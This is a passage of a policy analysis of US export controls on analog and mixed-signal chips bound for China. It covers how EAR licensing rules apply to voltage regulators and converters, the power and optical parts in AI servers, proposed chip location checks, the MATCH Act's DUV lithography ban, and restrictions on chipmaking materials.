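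These results assume that no other control applies. They differ because each paragraph of the section has its own scope. The supercomputer paragraph lists six entries for chips, including 3A001 and 3A991, but leaves out EAR99. The paragraph on advanced plants covers "any items subject to the EAR". When the seller doesn't know how advanced a plant is, only production equipment, materials, software and technology need a license, and finished chips don't. The toolmaker paragraph covers everything on the control list.

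An American seller needs a license to supply a regulator for repairing the power supply of an etching machine in Shanghai if the seller knows the machine is in a plant that makes logic chips at the 16/14-nanometer node or below. The seller doesn't need a license to supply the same regulator for an accelerator in a Chinese supercomputer.

The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can do 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within about 1,180 cubic meters. Roughly 1,500 H200s would reach that. Because the definition doesn't count 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster of accelerators built only for AI could be very powerful without meeting it.

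Chip testers contain many precise converters and amplifiers, and whether the controls cover these parts depends on how the buyer uses them. The paragraph on advanced plants does not count assembly, packaging and testing as production if they leave the chip's technology level unchanged, so it would ordinarily not cover a replacement converter for a tester in a packaging plant. The toolmaker paragraph covers the same converter if a Chinese company buys it to build testers.

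The licensing policy softens these restrictions. BIS presumes approval for users headquartered in the United States or a partner country, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in them. It reviews applications case by case, even for Chinese users, if a foreign product outside the section does the same job. Many European and Japanese voltage regulators meet that condition.

BIS could extend the "any item" wording from advanced plants to supercomputers and toolmakers. That would catch the regulator in both cases, but it would also catch ordinary parts such as screws and fans. In October 2025 the House Select Committee recommended restricting parts that China could use to build its own chipmaking machines. The committee was mainly concerned with specialized components, but those parts also include analog chips, because the machines need converters to read their sensors and precise amplifiers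 to drive their motors. Germany and Japan in particular would need similar restrictions for such a rule to work, since companies in both countries supply the same industry.

### The analog parts of an AI server

An eight-accelerator server contains far more analog and mixed-signal chips than accelerators, and most of them handle power. An H200 uses up to 700 watts. If 600 of those go to the processor at 0.8 volts, the current is 750 amperes. That is much more than one regulator can supply, so designers put many power stages in parallel and switch them in turn. At 50 amperes per stage, one accelerator needs 15 stages and the server needs 120, plus the chips that coordinate them and the converters that step the supply down from about 50 volts.

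Clock chips synchronize the processors, memory and network connections. Optical modules turn electrical signals into light for the fibers between servers. A common type carries 800 billion bits per second over eight channels. Each channel sends about 53 billion two-bit symbols per second, and a receiver's converter must sample each symbol at least once. That sampling rate is more than 40 times the 3A001 limit for an 8-bit converter, but the limits apply only to converters with at least 8 bits, and these typically have about 7.

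Restricting such parts could in principle slow down Chinese AI servers without restricting the accelerators inside them. Power-chip sellers would also know more than usual about how their parts will be used, because their engineers often help the customer design the power supply for a particular processor. But Infineon and Renesas make competing power stages, and Chinese companies are entering the market. Restricting optical parts could hurt American data centers first, because the Chinese company Innolight, the largest maker of optical modules, builds many of them around processors from Broadcom and Marvell and sells them to American cloud companies.

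Nobody appears to have proposed controlling the power, clock or optical chips in AI servers as a group. The November 2026 rule leaves them out. It also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as in online shops and social media, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers a lesser threat. Exporters of accelerators therefore have to find out what software a data center runs, which would be very hard for a company selling power stages through a distributor.

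### Location checks

Some members of Congress want to require location verification for accelerators. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require it for chips covered by 3A090 and related entries. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software for locating its chips, but installation was optional for customers.

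A data-center accelerator has a processor to calculate the signature, protected memory for the key and a network connection through its server. The regulator has none of these. A separate security chip costs roughly 50 cents in large quantities, half the regulator's price, and would still need an internet connection. A regulator in a missile may have no power until launch. The converter has a few pins for changing its settings, but it communicates only with the processor next to it, which the buyer controls.

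Even if a tracking circuit were free and worked perfectly, someone would still have to monitor billions of parts, most of them in products that people legitimately resell, repair and throw away. Location checks could work for the analog AI chip, which has digital cores and sits in a data center, but the bill would cover that chip only if 3A090 did.

### Design tools, equipment and materials

Restrictions on chipmaking supplies can only slow the Chinese companies that would make replacements for the three sample parts. They don't stop anyone from exporting the parts themselves.

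In May 2025 BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens that they needed licenses to supply chip design tools to China, including tools for older and analog chips. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal. Section 744.23 still controls software for designing advanced chips that a Chinese plant will make, but this leaves out nearly all analog work. Renewing that requirement would hurt Chinese designers of fast converters, who depend on accurate simulation. But China's own software is strongest in analog design, because its leading supplier, Empyrean, built its business there.

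The main proposal on equipment is the MATCH Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in April 2026. It would ban exports of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) explains that allies such as Japan and the Netherlands would have 150 days to show progress on tightening their own rules before the Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule. The House version leans more toward compelling allies and the Senate version emphasizes incentives more, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds the two identical in substance.

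The effect of a DUV ban on analog chipmaking depends largely on which machines it covers. The most capable ones, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, and chipmakers use them mainly for features below about 45 nanometers. A plant making regulators at 180 nanometers can use older dry machines, of which China already has many. Banning only immersion machines would barely affect that plant, while banning dry machines too would slow its expansion but cost Dutch and Japanese suppliers a lot of money.

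The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills on April 22. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) expected objections from the White House and from industry, which had already raised concerns about limits on chip tools. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the MATCH Act could disrupt supplies of memory chips made in China, which cloud companies and consumer electronics makers rely on. It also expects retaliation, citing April 2026 regulations that combined China's export controls and anti-sanctions rules into one set of tools for supply-chain disputes.

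Materials offer the United States less leverage. The supplement to the military end-user rule includes light-sensitive coatings for wavelengths between 245 and 370 nanometers, the range that older analog plants use, so an American supplier already needs a license to sell them to a Chinese military chip plant. Japanese companies make most of the world's supply of these coatings, so a wider ban would need the Japanese government's cooperation. For radar amplifiers, the equivalent material is the high-resistance silicon carbide wafer under the gallium nitride. The control list has long included these wafers, but Chinese companies such as SICC now make their own.
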